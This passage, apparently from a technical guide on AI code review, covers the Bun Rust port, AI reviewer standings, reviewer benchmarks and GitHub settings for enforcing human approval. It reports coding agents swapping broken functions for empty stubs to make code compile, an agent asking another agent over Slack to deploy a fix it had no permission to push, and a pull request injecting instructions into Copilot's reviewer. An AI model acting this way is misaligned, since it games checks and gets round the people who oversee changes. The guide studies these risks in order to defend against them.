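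The pull request added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a working year, to read them all. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which are in TypeScript and so could run against either version. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms, after confirming that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any. Willison (2026) describes the tests as a conformance suite, a set that defines how any version of the program must behave. The agents had not written these tests to suit their own translation, so the tests avoid the main weakness of agent-written evidence.

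The old program provided a second check. The Rust code follows the Zig code closely, so a reader can compare each file with its original. After the merge, people could also run both versions on the same job. In one of Sumner's comparisons, 2,000 builds in a row used 6,745 MB of memory in the old version and 609 MB in the new. Prisma, a database company that runs its hosting service on Bun, reports that the old version leaked past 900 MiB after about 96 rounds of a test script, while the new one peaked at around 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. These comparisons show that particular faults are gone, but they provide little evidence about parts of Bun that nobody compared.

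People read much less of the code than the tests covered. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, read over the resulting guides, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. During the port, Sumner mostly watched the process. When agents interpreted an instruction to get the code compiling as permission to replace broken functions with empty ones, Sumner changed their instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. AI reviewers compared the new code with the old, and Sumner checked that they were catching differences. Sumner also reported "manually reading a lot of the code myself", but it is unclear how much.

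Liu (2026) objects that code nobody on the team has fully read remains a black box to its maintainers, however thorough the tests, and that the risk falls on every engineer who runs Bun in production. Sumner answers that anybody who understands the old code will understand the new code, because it is a mechanical translation. That is probably true of the program's structure, but most of the faults found later came from lines that look the same in both languages and behave differently.

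By July 2026 the team had fixed all 19 known regressions, which are things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. One involved an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. In Zig, the code inside an assertion always runs. The Rust equivalent that the agents chose is left out of the version users get, along with any code inside it, so a step that kept track of changed files silently stopped running. A person comparing the two lines could easily have approved them. In another regression, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

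Other problems could be found without a user noticing a failure. *Bun Rust Rewrite (2026)* summarises a report, filed within days of the merge, that one function let supposedly safe Rust code use memory that was no longer valid, the kind of error the port was meant to prevent. The agents had also left notes in the code about unfinished work. In Sumner's *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog* (2026), a pull request merged in June, the team dealt with 2,327 of them. Many were out of date, but some marked real, minor bugs. A search for such notes before the merge would have been an easy acceptance criterion to apply.

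Nineteen regressions in a million lines is about one for every 53,000 lines added, which is few for a change of this size. But the count dates from before the first stable release, when fewer people were using the new version. Later totals don't show whether wider use exposed more regressions from the port. Bun 1.4.1 fixed 202 issues, but across the whole program, not just the port, and the two regressions fixed in Bun 1.4.2 came from changes made in 1.4.1.

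Reading a sample would not have found many of the 19. If Sumner had read one line in 20, chosen at random, he would have read about 50,000 lines and found, on average, one of the faults. Sampling works much better for mistakes that agents repeat throughout a change, such as the empty functions, because almost any sample will contain some. Waiting and use were better ways for the team to find rare faults. The team left 14 weeks between the merge and the stable release, which *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced on 20 August. In that time, volunteers tried early versions, Anthropic moved its own Claude Code to the port, and the team constantly fed generated input to the parts of Bun that read files. By July, 100 billion runs on generated input had led to around 15 pull requests.

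Gergely concludes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a team copying Bun's approach needs an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well. The team also needs an old program that already gives the right answers. If a payments team moved its refund function to another language, it could run last year's refunds through both versions and compare the amounts to the penny. A new loyalty scheme would have no old version to compare with, so the team would have to build it in pieces small enough for somebody to read.

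## Deciding what an AI reviewer's findings and approvals count for

In the Bun port, AI reviewers compared the new code with the old, but Sumner decided when to merge. Other teams leave more decisions to AI reviewers. A team that uses an AI reviewer has to decide what happens when the reviewer reports a fault and when it reports nothing.

### Four possible standings

| Standing | If it reports a fault | If it reports nothing | What is left to a person |
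|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The submitter and verifier weigh the finding | Nothing changes | Checking and approving every change |
| Blocker | The merge stops until somebody fixes the fault or dismisses the finding | A person still has to approve | Approving every change and ruling on disputed findings |
| Approver of low-risk changes | The change goes back to the submitter or on to a verifier | The change can merge | Defining low risk, checking everything else and sampling the approvals |
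| Sole reviewer | The agent that wrote the change revises it | The change can merge, whatever its risk | Choosing the work, setting the criteria and watching the results |

The submitter is accountable for the change in every case. Intercom, Vercel and teams that use Cursor's approving agent automatically approve low-risk changes.

An AI reviewer that can block changes is useful if the faults it reports are usually real, because each false alarm holds up a sound change. Letting it approve changes is safe only if the ones it passes are usually sound. A reviewer that seldom comments but is always right when it does would be good at blocking but bad at approving, because it would let too many faulty changes through.

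The AI reviewer that Anthropic sells to other companies is advisory. It posts comments on a pull request, and its CI check always ends as "neutral", so branch protection never stops a merge because of it. A team can make it block merges by having its own CI read the number of important findings and fail if there are any. But the check is also neutral when the review crashes or times out, so the team's CI should treat a missing number as a failure, not as zero. A review costs $15–25 on average. At 200 changes a week, the payments team would pay $3,000–5,000 a week to have each change reviewed once.

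An AI reviewer's findings can do harm even when they are only advisory, if they draw human reviewers' attention to the wrong things. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers with AI help found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones.

### Anthropic's internal system

When someone opens a pull request at Anthropic, several AI agents review it, each with its own narrow task. Clinton says they can look up background information, including records of past incidents. An agent that reports a fault must also write a proof that the fault is real. Conventional security scanners post their results on the same pull request. Further tests check rules that must always hold, such as "user A can never read user B's data", and can trigger extra human review.

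Anthropic sorts its codebase by risk to decide where an agent's approval is enough. A person must approve every change to the most critical parts. Elsewhere, the company logs each automatic approval with the signals and reasoning behind it, and people review a sample weighted towards riskier code. If they found that an agent had approved a faulty refund function because it assumed one refund per order, the team could search the logs for other approvals that relied on the same assumption.

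At Anthropic, a new AI reviewer starts in shadow mode, a trial period in which a person must approve its comments. The security team also tries to get malicious changes past it. Clinton writes that this continues until the reviewer has earned trust, but gives no threshold.

One incident shows why reviewers need to be separate from the agents they check. An agent that investigates failures had no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent on Slack and asked it to push a fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. If an AI approval had been enough for that code, the two agents could have changed the live system without a person approving the change.

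When Anthropic launched its review product in March 2026, it said that the product "won't approve PRs" and that approval was "still a human call". By August, Clinton was describing automatic approvals inside the company. These come from a different system, since the product still doesn't approve anything, but Anthropic now lets its internal AI reviewers make a decision that the product leaves to people. Clinton also writes that engineers own final approval. For changes that agents approve, this presumably means that engineers are responsible for the result, not that they read the code first. Clinton does not report what share of changes merge this way or how often they cause problems.

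Anthropic has published three main figures about the system, and each measures something different:

- **Pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%.** This is how often a review gives people something to discuss. It could rise without the reviewers catching a single extra bug. Clinton repeated the March figures in August, so they reveal nothing about the months between.
- **Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect.** This counts false alarms, but only those that somebody took the trouble to mark. An engineer who ignores a mistaken comment leaves no trace. The figure supports using the system as a blocker, but it has no bearing on how many faults the system misses.
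- **The current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site.** This comes closest to measuring misses. All of these bugs had reached customers, so catching a third would be a real gain, but two thirds would have got through again. The estimate may also be too high, since the reviewers can look up past incidents and Clinton does not explain whether the test hid those records from them.

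Anthropic's launch figures also show that small changes are not always simple. The reviewers reported something on 31% of changes under 50 lines, compared with 84% of those over 1,000 lines. One finding was about a single changed line that would have stopped a live service from authenticating, and the engineer said they would not have caught it alone.

### OpenAI's agent-reviewed product

A small team at OpenAI has made human review optional for a whole product. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, spent five months directing Codex, the company's coding agent, which wrote all the code, tests and documentation. By February 2026 the product had about a million lines, from roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of users inside OpenAI. Codex reviews its own change, requests reviews from other agents and revises the change until they all approve.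 It often merges the result itself.

At 500 lines an hour, reading everything would have taken each engineer nearly five hours a day. A million lines from 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines per pull request, and each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day.

The engineers instead use their judgement to choose the work, turn user feedback into acceptance criteria and check the outcome. They also turn their opinions about good code into rules that a program can enforce. For example, the product's code is divided into a fixed set of layers, and automatic checks reject any change that makes one layer depend on another in the wrong direction. When Codex struggles with a task, the engineers work out which tool or piece of information it lacked and have Codex add it. They have also given it access to the running product and its logs, so it can reproduce a bug and confirm a fix works.

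Lopopolo reports much less about quality than about speed. Codex copied weak patterns already in the codebase, and the team at first spent every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up what it called "AI slop", but could not keep up. Agents now search regularly for code that breaks the team's written principles and propose small corrections, most of which take a person less than a minute to review. Lopopolo gives no count of bugs or outages, and acknowledges that nobody knows how well the design of such a product will remain coherent over several years.

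The team accepts few blocking gates because it finds that mistakes are easy to correct and that waiting delays work too much. That is reasonable for a test version used mainly by colleagues, who can report a fault and wait for the next version. It would be a poor reason to let agents alone approve refund code, where some mistakes can't be reversed.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues more broadly that coding agents can replace human reviewers. It relies partly on scores from SWE-bench, the larger problem set from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn. Early systems solved about 1.7% of the problems, and the best agents solved more than 70% by late 2025. But these scores measure how well agents fix reported problems, while reviewers have to notice unreported ones. METR's maintainers would also have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed such tests.

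Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* repeats Intercom's argument that all of Intercom's past outages came from changes a person had approved. This shows that human approval does not prevent all outages. It does not show that AI approval would do better, because if a company requires a person to approve every change, any change that causes an outage will have been approved by a person.

### What AI reviewers catch and miss

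In 2026, four research teams published independent tests of how many known problems AI reviewers report in real pull requests. The tests appear in *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar); *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues); *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues); and *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues).

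| Test | Published | What the reviewer had to find | Pull requests or changes | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar | March | Issues that human reviewers had raised | 350 | 15–31% across eight models |
| Yang, He and colleagues | October | Bugs that people had found before or after the merge | 1,000 | 71.9% for the best model |
| Yang, Yang and colleagues | October | Security flaws in nine large projects, including Firefox | 265 | 32.5–78.1% across eight models |
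| Pereira and colleagues | November | Bugs in open-source Python projects | 174 | About 33% for the best systems |

The results differ so much partly because the tests were different. In Kumar's test, AI reviewers got no credit for finding a real bug that the human reviewers had not mentioned, and the figures in the table come from reviewers that saw only the diff. Pereira and colleagues published last but used older models, such as GPT-5.2, in simple setups. Yang, He and colleagues let newer models search the whole codebase, and counted a bug as found if it was among a reviewer's first five findings. On their test, the best score rose from 47.7% with a model released in February 2026 to 71.9% with one released in July. The one-third figure is therefore out of date as an estimate of what the best reviewers can do.

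Pereira and colleagues found that AI judges rated 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that asked its engineers whether they liked the comments would have got a misleadingly good answer. The same caution applies to Anthropic's 54% figure and its low rate of findings marked incorrect.

Yang, He and colleagues also calculate that people and the best model would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. They built the test so that human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge and missed the other half, and the model found 64.2% of those they missed (50% + 64.2% of 50% = 82.1%). The calculation assumes that people would still catch everything they caught before. If they read less carefully because an AI has already reviewed the change, the total will be lower.

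For a team deciding whether to add an AI reviewer, the 64.2% matters most, because people had missed those bugs. But the test includes only bugs that somebody eventually found, so it can't measure how many remain unknown to both people and models.

The reviewers did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed several kinds of work, and on bug fixes. Yang, He and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may concentrate on whether a bug fix is plausible and miss what else it breaks. Bugs visible in the diff were much easier to find than those that required knowledge from elsewhere. People were better than the models at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at spotting severe bugs.

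The double-refund fix posed two of these difficulties, because it was a bug fix and the diff did not show that customers return items separately.

Companies' private code may contain more bugs that are not visible in the diff. Yang, He and colleagues ran 800 further tests on two very large private codebases at one company, and performance was up to 25.5% lower than on the open-source projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, though this difference explained only a fifth of the performance gap. Published scores on open-source code therefore probably overstate how well a reviewer will perform on a company's own systems.

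In the security test, 68% of misses came with a finding in a file that contained the flaw, but the finding described a different problem. Such a finding can still help when the AI advises a human reviewer, who may notice the real flaw while following it up. It is much less useful when the AI is the only reviewer, because the coding agent may fix the problem described, satisfy the reviewer and leave the flaw in place.

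### Whether AI reviewers share blind spots

The main objection to having models review model-written code is that the models writing and reviewing it have learned from much the same material, so they may get the same things wrong. Clinton replies that separate agents with narrow tasks "do not share biases and blindspots", can catch each other's mistakes, and don't have to spread their effort across too many questions.

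Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models judged their own work more leniently in the conversation where they had produced it than in a new one. But a new conversation may not help a model find more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and found no significant difference between reviews in the original conversation and reviews in a new one. The two results are compatible because a new conversation may remove a model's leniency towards its own work without giving it any new knowledge.

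Adding a review by a different model may be more likely to catch errors the first review missed than repeating the review with the same model, but the evidence is mixed. In Song's experiment, one review by the model that wrote the material and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. However, the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer. The results also depend on planted errors and on a program that matched them with the reviewers' findings.

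Yang, He and colleagues ran a similar test with real bugs. Three combined reviews from different models found slightly fewer bugs than three from one model.

| Arrangement | Bugs that human reviewers had caught | Bugs found after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Three reviews by the same model | 68.0% | 53.6% |
| Three reviews by different models | 66.8% | 52.8% |
| A lead agent that divides the work among others | 61.9% | 55.0% |

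The test in the last row comes closest to testing Clinton's argument for narrow tasks. Dividing the work caught more of the bugs that people had missed but fewer of the others, at more than three times the cost. Anthropic's reviewers may do better because engineers choose their tasks in advance, whereas the lead agent in this test had to choose them itself. Specialised security tools also had mixed results in tests by Yang, Yang and colleagues. OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer of the flaws than the same model did without it. Anthropic's Defending Code found 7.7 points more on the changes it completed, but at about ten times the typical cost.

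The strongest evidence of shared misses comes from the same security test, where all eight models missed 23 of the 265 flaws. If their misses had been unrelated, multiplying the eight miss rates would give an expected total of about 0.05. Some of the 23 may be hard for anyone to find, not just AI. Defending Code, a more thorough method, completed reviews of 22 of the changes containing these flaws and found six of the flaws, though each report that identified one listed more than a dozen findings.

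Separate reviewers can also fail together because they read the same misleading text. In one case from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model that Yang, He and colleagues tried approved a faulty condition. A code comment and the pull request's description both described what the condition should do, and the models treated this as what it did. The double-refund fix could easily have misled its reviewers in the same way, since its code and test were both written for one refund per order.

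Clinton's claim that separate agents don't share blind spots is therefore too strong. A new context makes a model less lenient with its own work, and using a different model or a narrower task sometimes finds more problems, but it is more dependable to give the reviewer evidence that the coding agent did not produce. In tests by Yang, He and colleagues, one model took a program that extracts video details and ran it on nine archived web pages. The program worked on only two, which exposed a bug that other models had missed. Such checks are still unusual, as reviewers spent only 8% of their steps running code and most of the rest reading and searching. The payments team could give its AI reviewer recordings of real refunds to run and a written note that one order can have several refunds, because the model has no other access to Chloe's knowledge of customers.

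### When to raise or lower the standing

The same catch rate can be good enough for one tier and far too low for another. Suppose one change in 20 contains a bug, and the AI reviewer catches 64% of them. The payments team makes 120 low-tier changes a week, so about two bugs would get through weekly, most of them harmless, such as a misaligned button. It also makes 20 high-tier changes a week, so one bug would get through about every three weeks, and it might be another double refund. The team should therefore decide separately for each tier how much the reviewer's findings and approvals count.

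An adviser can become a blocker once people rarely dismiss its findings as wrong. The team can take this step early, because a mistaken block costs a few minutes if the verifier can override it with a written reason. Approval needs stronger evidence:

- The reviewer finds most of the serious bugs in a set from the team's own history, without access to the later fixes. Yang, He and colleagues recommend building such a set, and the fall in performance on private code is a good reason to do so.
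- During a trial in which people still decide, the reviewer would have approved almost nothing that they refused for a good reason.
- The codebase contains the knowledge a reviewer needs for that type of change.
- The team can quickly undo both the change and its effects. At Intercom, merged code reaches customers in 12 minutes on average, so a broken button need not stay broken for long.
- People keep checking a sample of the approvals that is large enough to reveal rare faults.

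Meeting these conditions can save a lot of time. Phamous and colleagues report that the average time to merge at Vercel fell from 29 hours to 10.9 hours after the company allowed low-risk changes to merge without a human reviewer.

A team should give an AI reviewer's findings and approvals less weight whenever the evidence for trusting it no longer applies, most commonly because the model has changed. In the tests by Yang, He and colleagues, some upgrades that improved the overall score still lost up to 8.9% of cases that the older model had got right. According to Stark, the software company Ona treats a change of model as a material change to its approval policy. Its head of product design and engineering must also approve any change to the reviewer's criteria or instructions, which stops an engineer from making the reviewer more permissive to get a change through.

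If a defect escapes in a change that the AI reviewer approved, the team should also suspend automatic approval for that type of change until they know why the reviewer missed it. They should also suspend it if the people who check the sample begin to disagree with the approvals, or if contributions start arriving from outside the company, since an outside contributor could write a description intended to mislead the reviewer.

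The payments team could let its AI reviewer approve low-tier changes, block medium-tier ones and advise Chloe and Dan on refunds. When the reviewer gets a new model, it would go back to advising on all three tiers, and the team would rerun its set of past bugs before letting it approve changes again. The two-returns fault belongs in that set, with a description as confident as the coding agent would have written.

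## Making the platform enforce the check and record it

The payments team has decided that its AI reviewer may approve low-tier changes but only advise on refunds. So far, this rule is written down but not enforced. If the team's GitHub settings require one approval and count the AI reviewer's, a refund change can merge before Chloe has opened it. The team needs settings that prevent this and a record that will still show who checked the change a year later.

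### Which checks stop the work

Farrag and Saber looked at both needs when they compared coding tools' documentation with providers' terms. In August 2026 they archived 121 documents, 107 of them distinct, including pages on four tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and 18 policy documents from seven providers.

They followed a change through nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running automated checks, review, approval, merge and deployment. They looked for five dimensions of accountability: authority (who may cause an event), verification (who has to check it), consequence (whom the terms hold responsible), execution (who carried the event out and under whose name) and record (what trace it leaves and how long the trace lasts).

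The table classifies five real mechanisms by whether work stops until the check occurs and whether the checker is a person. An earlier single scale, from enforced through advised to absent, did not fit Cursor's approving agent, which can withhold an approval even though no person does the checking.

| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Work stops until the check occurs | GitHub's approval before CI runs on Copilot's pull requests | CI checks that GitHub requires before a merge; Cursor's approving agent |
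| Work can go on without it | GitHub's written advice to check Copilot's work thoroughly | Bugbot, Cursor's AI reviewer, which reports faults |

When Copilot opens a pull request, CI doesn't run until somebody with write access to the codebase clicks a button, because CI jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub can enforce only the click, so somebody who hasn't read the code can still start the run. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets teams skip the click if they want test results sooner despite the risk.

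Required CI checks and Cursor's approving agent are in the same cell, but a CI check might apply a rule written in advance, such as that all tests must pass, while Cursor's agent judges the particular change and submits an approval. Farrag and Saber point out that some bots have long approved changes under fixed rules and others have read diffs and commented on them. Farrag and Saber had not seen one product both read diffs and approve changes.

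Of the 18 mechanisms classified, 15 stop the work until the check occurs. But for 13 of those 15, a team either has to switch the mechanism on or can switch it off or bypass it. The two exceptions are the prompt that Devin shows before it deploys to its own hosting service and GitHub's rule that Copilot cannot approve or merge its own pull request. However, GitHub also lets a user tell a Copilot session to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as the rules allow.

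The count of 15 is also generous. It includes four mechanisms that work only in a particular mode, such as plan approval in Claude Code's plan mode. For nine of the 15, Farrag and Saber had to infer the default, usually from an instruction to turn the mechanism on. A team should therefore look at its own settings instead of assuming a documented check is running.

No record in the documents shows that anyone carried out the check the provider's terms require. GitHub's audit log, which lists who did what in an organisation, records an approval and a comment-only review as the same event with the same fields.

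A team can find out who endorsed a change on GitHub, but not what that person looked at. Farrag and Saber go too far on the first point when they conclude that, seven months after a merge, the published record cannot show who endorsed a change or on what basis. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, a separate record holds each reviewer's name, whether they approved, which commit they reviewed and when. Nobody can delete a review once the reviewer has submitted it.

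The study is also limited to documentation, which may differ from practice. A team may have turned on every control, and a tool may have a gate that its maker never documented. Farrag and Saber chose the four tools for their prominence and left out others, such as OpenAI's Codex. The classification held up well when a second person repeated part of it without seeing the original labels. They agreed with the original on 23 of 25 decisions, and the two disagreements revealed that a page had failed to download.

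The study's claims that something was absent held up much less well. Readers who had not made the claims refuted five of the original eight. For example, the first reading found nothing that stopped Claude Code from merging. A later reader found a page saying that in auto mode, where the agent works without asking permission for each step, a second model blocks the merge of any pull request that no human has approved. The finding that no record shows the demanded check is also a claim of absence. Other readers confirmed it from the same pages, but because five of the eight claims failed, a team should treat it as only probable.

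Peralta and colleagues, whose work Farrag and Saber cite, manually inspected 717 agent-written pull requests. Of those that had merged, 15.4% showed explicit signs of a reviewer's involvement and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. Someone may still have read the second group carefully without leaving a record.

### What the providers' terms ask of users

Providers' terms make users responsible for output as a whole, but leave each company to decide who checks a change and when. Farrag and Saber searched all 18 policy documents for words naming the nine events and found 70 uses, none of them about software work. "Assignment", for instance, meant transferring the agreement to another company.

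Cursor's terms, last updated on 13 August 2026, make users "responsible for evaluating" its suggestions and for the risks of using them. Another clause makes users solely responsible for the results when a feature runs suggested code that nobody has reviewed, and for having safeguards, testing and monitoring in place. Neither clause mentions Cursor's approving agent, which evaluates a change on the user's behalf and records the result as an approval. Farrag and Saber also checked 32 pages of Cursor's documentation and found no general requirement that a person approve an agent's changes before they merge.

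This is consistent on an ordinary reading of contracts. Someone who delegates a duty to a contractor usually remains responsible for it, and the same holds for delegating it to software. But it is hard to prove that anybody performed the duty. If the shop's refunds went wrong and Cursor's lawyers asked whether the shop had evaluated the code, an approval would not settle the question, because it looks the same whether a person or the agent made the judgement.

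It may even be unclear who gave an approval. Cursor's automations use the login of whoever set them up until the team switches them to a shared account. Farrag and Saber found no statement that GitHub labels the shared account's actions as an agent's.

GitHub's terms require individual users to review, test and validate AI output before they use it. Farrag and Saber searched for 21 expressions of a duty to check, such as "validate", and found nine of them in the individual terms but none in the AI terms for companies that buy volume licences. Two related documents for these companies contain one each, but neither use imposes a duty. The companies most likely to run agents on a large scale therefore have the least explicit instructions to check the agents' work.

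One explanation, though it does not fit every provider, is that business contracts often leave out duties that the general law already imposes. Anthropic's consumer and commercial terms each contain six of the 21. The AI terms of Sourcegraph, which sells coding tools to businesses, are shorter than GitHub's (647 words against 951) but still make customers "solely responsible for reviewing and validating any Outputs before use". However, a word search measures how lawyers drafted a document, not what the customer must do. GitHub's volume terms also refer to Microsoft documents that the study did not collect.

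A company with a volume licence would still be wise to require the check. It can do so in its own policy and say there who performs it. The payments team's table already does this for every part of its code.

### AI approvals that count like a colleague's

By late 2026, several products could submit an approval that counts toward a merge. What a team has to configure depends on how each one works.

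Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes an agent that reads policy files stored beside the code, scores the risk of a change and considers the findings of Cursor's other AI reviewers. The agent then approves the change or asks a person to review it. It doesn't approve a change that exceeds the team's maximum risk or in which the other reviewers find something that needs a human. A pull request that edits a policy file can't loosen its own review, because the agent uses the version of the file already in the shared codebase or leaves the decision to a person.

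Four details could surprise a team:

- If the agent declines to approve, its status check on the pull request still shows success, unless the team turns on an option called "Fail Check When Not Approved". A team that made this check a condition for merging could see a green tick on a refund change that the agent had declined.
- The agent waits about eight minutes for other reviewers that have started work, and withholds approval if they don't finish. If a reviewer has skipped the latest commit, the agent decides without it. Bugbot skips later commits when a team has set it to run once per pull request, so the final version may get the least checking.
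- Policy files override the team's maximum risk. A permissive file in one folder could let the agent approve changes there that the general threshold would stop.
- On Cursor's Team plans, every member can edit the agent's settings. Only its Enterprise plans reserve this for administrators.

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced the same ability on 1 September, 16 days after Farrag and Saber collected their documents. The ability is off by default, but administrators can allow it for a whole company, an organisation or a single codebase, and can limit it to certain files. Copilot's approval then satisfies the merge rule just as a teammate's does.

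Copilot has a weakness that Cursor's agent avoids. GitHub explains that Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch under review so that people can test new instructions before merging them. Once Copilot's approvals count, someone could add a line to a pull request telling Copilot to ignore problems in the refund code. A team that allows these approvals should leave every instruction file off the list of files Copilot may approve, so that a person has to approve any change to them.

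Smaller companies offer similar products. Greptile's *Auto approve PRs* describes automatic approval of changes up to a chosen risk level, as long as Greptile's own review scores them five out of five. cubic's *Auto approval* describes a "Shadow" mode, which only shows what cubic would have approved, and a "Live" mode, which submits a real GitHub approval. One of cubic's policies approves any change in which its reviewer finds no issues, whatever the risk.

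### Five settings, in order

The simplest way to require approval on GitHub is to set a minimum number of approvals, such as one or two, but Anthropic warns that GitHub can count a bot's approval toward that number. Even if a refund change needs two approvals, they could come from Copilot and Ben, who has never worked on refunds. The following settings make sure the right person approves.

**Give every file a human code owner.** GitHub reads owners from a file called CODEOWNERS, and an option makes an owner's approval compulsory. The payments team's file could look like this:

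```
*                @amina
/refunds/        @chloe @dan
/card-charging/  @ben @elena
/ledger/         @amina
/tax/            @farid @chloe
/checkout/       @grace @hugo
/deployment/     @amina
/.github/        @amina @hugo
```

The last line that matches a file decides who owns it, so the star comes first. It matches everything, which gives an owner to any file the team forgot. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that anybody with write access could otherwise approve changes to a file that had no owner. The final line in the list assigns an owner to the CODEOWNERS file itself, which the team keeps in the .github folder. If that file had no owner, an agent could remove Chloe's name in one pull request and change the refund function in the next. GitHub also skips lines it can't parse and ignores usernames that don't exist, so the team should check for errors after every edit.

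This setting has two gaps. First, when a line names two owners, one approval is enough, although the team wants both Chloe and Dan to check high-tier refund changes. Second, Amina approves ledger changes but Elena checks them, so GitHub would require Amina's approval but not Elena's review. Requiring two approvals doesn't help, because the second could come from anybody with write access, or from a bot. A small CI program can close both gaps by reading GitHub's review record and failing unless the people named in the team's table have approved the latest commit.

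**The platform should require approval from someone other than the requester.** GitHub does this for its own agent. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if Dan asks Copilot for a change, his approval doesn't count toward the required number. When an agent works under Dan's own account, he can't approve its pull requests, because GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* bars authors from approving their own.

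Both rules may miss agents from other companies. Devin, for example, commits under a bot's name, and GitHub may have no way to detect that Dan gave it the task. Another option requires approval from someone other than the last person to push a commit, but Dan can still approve if the bot pushed last. The team can require each pull request to name the person who gave the agent the task, and set the CI program to reject that person's approval.

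**The platform should cancel approvals when the code changes.** Without this setting, Farid could get one version approved and merge another. *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, describes attackers adding dangerous code just before a merge. GitHub's *About protected branches* calls such pull requests "hijacked" and recommends cancelling old approvals as the safer choice.

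Coding agents make the problem more common, even without an attacker, because they keep pushing fixes in response to comments and failed tests. The risk is greatest with auto-merge, an option that merges a pull request as soon as it meets every condition, perhaps hours after the verifier has moved on. GitHub turns auto-merge off if somebody without write access pushes new code, but leaves it on if an agent with write access does. Cancelling approvals means the verifier has to look again, but the team can keep that rare by asking Chloe for her approval only after the agent has dealt with every comment and CI has passed.

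GitHub's branch protection does not by default apply to administrators or anyone else with permission to bypass it, so the team should turn bypassing off. Farrag and Saber also found that some products request bypass permission. If a rule about who may write commits blocks Copilot, GitHub suggests adding Copilot to the list of accounts that may bypass the rule. Cursor's merge queue, which lines up approved changes and merges them in turn, needs permission to bypass merge restrictions. GitHub lets a team apply several sets of rules at once, so the team can put the rule that blocks Copilot in its own set. Copilot can then bypass that rule but not the one that requires Chloe's approval.

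When an emergency comes up, Amina can name another verifier for the payments team in writing, which is better than the bypass people usually argue for. She adds the name to the CODEOWNERS file, and Hugo approves the edit. This takes a few minutes longer than a bypass, but the commit records who allowed what.

**Agents should not have access to code owners' credentials.** An agent that can use Chloe's login can approve as Chloe, and GitHub would accept the approval under all the settings above. This could easily happen by accident because many agents run on an engineer's computer with that engineer's access. Claude Code already answers review comments under the human's GitHub account, with only a label in the text to show that the agent wrote them. Each agent should have its own account, which should not be listed in the CODEOWNERS file. For the same reason, the team should switch any Cursor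 automation to the shared account before giving it permission to approve.

Together, these settings require a person to approve every change, but the team has decided to let its AI reviewer approve low-tier changes. GitHub assigns owners by file, whereas the tier depends on what a change does. The team could leave a few harmless folders without an owner, such as those for help pages and error messages, and let the AI reviewer approve changes only there. Spelling corrections in those folders would then merge without Chloe's approval, but a trivial tidy-up of the refund function would still need it. Alternatively, the CI program could work out each change's tier and require a person's approval only above the low tier. That would follow the team's tiers exactly, but a fault in the program would affect every change, so changes to it belong in the high tier.

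### A record of what the person checked

These settings can guarantee that Chloe clicked the approve button, while a verification record describes what she did beforehand. Dan, for example, could have written the record in the right-hand column for Farid's migration, which added request IDs to the refunds table.

| Field | What it holds | Dan's record |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Who checked, and their part in the work | Dan, verifier. I did not write or direct this change. |
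| Version checked | The exact commit | 7c41e09, which includes the check that pauses the migration |
| Criteria | What the change had to meet, and who accepted those conditions | The five criteria in the plan, which Chloe accepted before the work began |
| Evidence | Results, with links, and what the person did themselves | Farid's rehearsal on a copy of all 12 million refunds met all five. I read the code. I also set the pause limit to 0.1 seconds on the copy, and the migration paused. |
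| Exceptions | Anything that failed or that nobody checked, and who accepted it | Nobody has tested this with customers using the system. I accept that because the migration pauses if a refund waits more than 2 seconds. |
| Result | The decision and its time | Approved, 14 October 2026, 15:20 |

The version matters because Farid added the pause after Dan and Chloe had read the code. An earlier approval would have covered a migration that could not pause. Chloe writes her own record because she accepted the plan and may have looked at different things.

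The exceptions field will probably be the most useful to somebody investigating later. If refunds stall on the night of the migration, the investigator can see at once that nobody had tested it under live traffic, and that Dan knew this. If there are no exceptions, the field should read "none" to show that the verifier considered the question.

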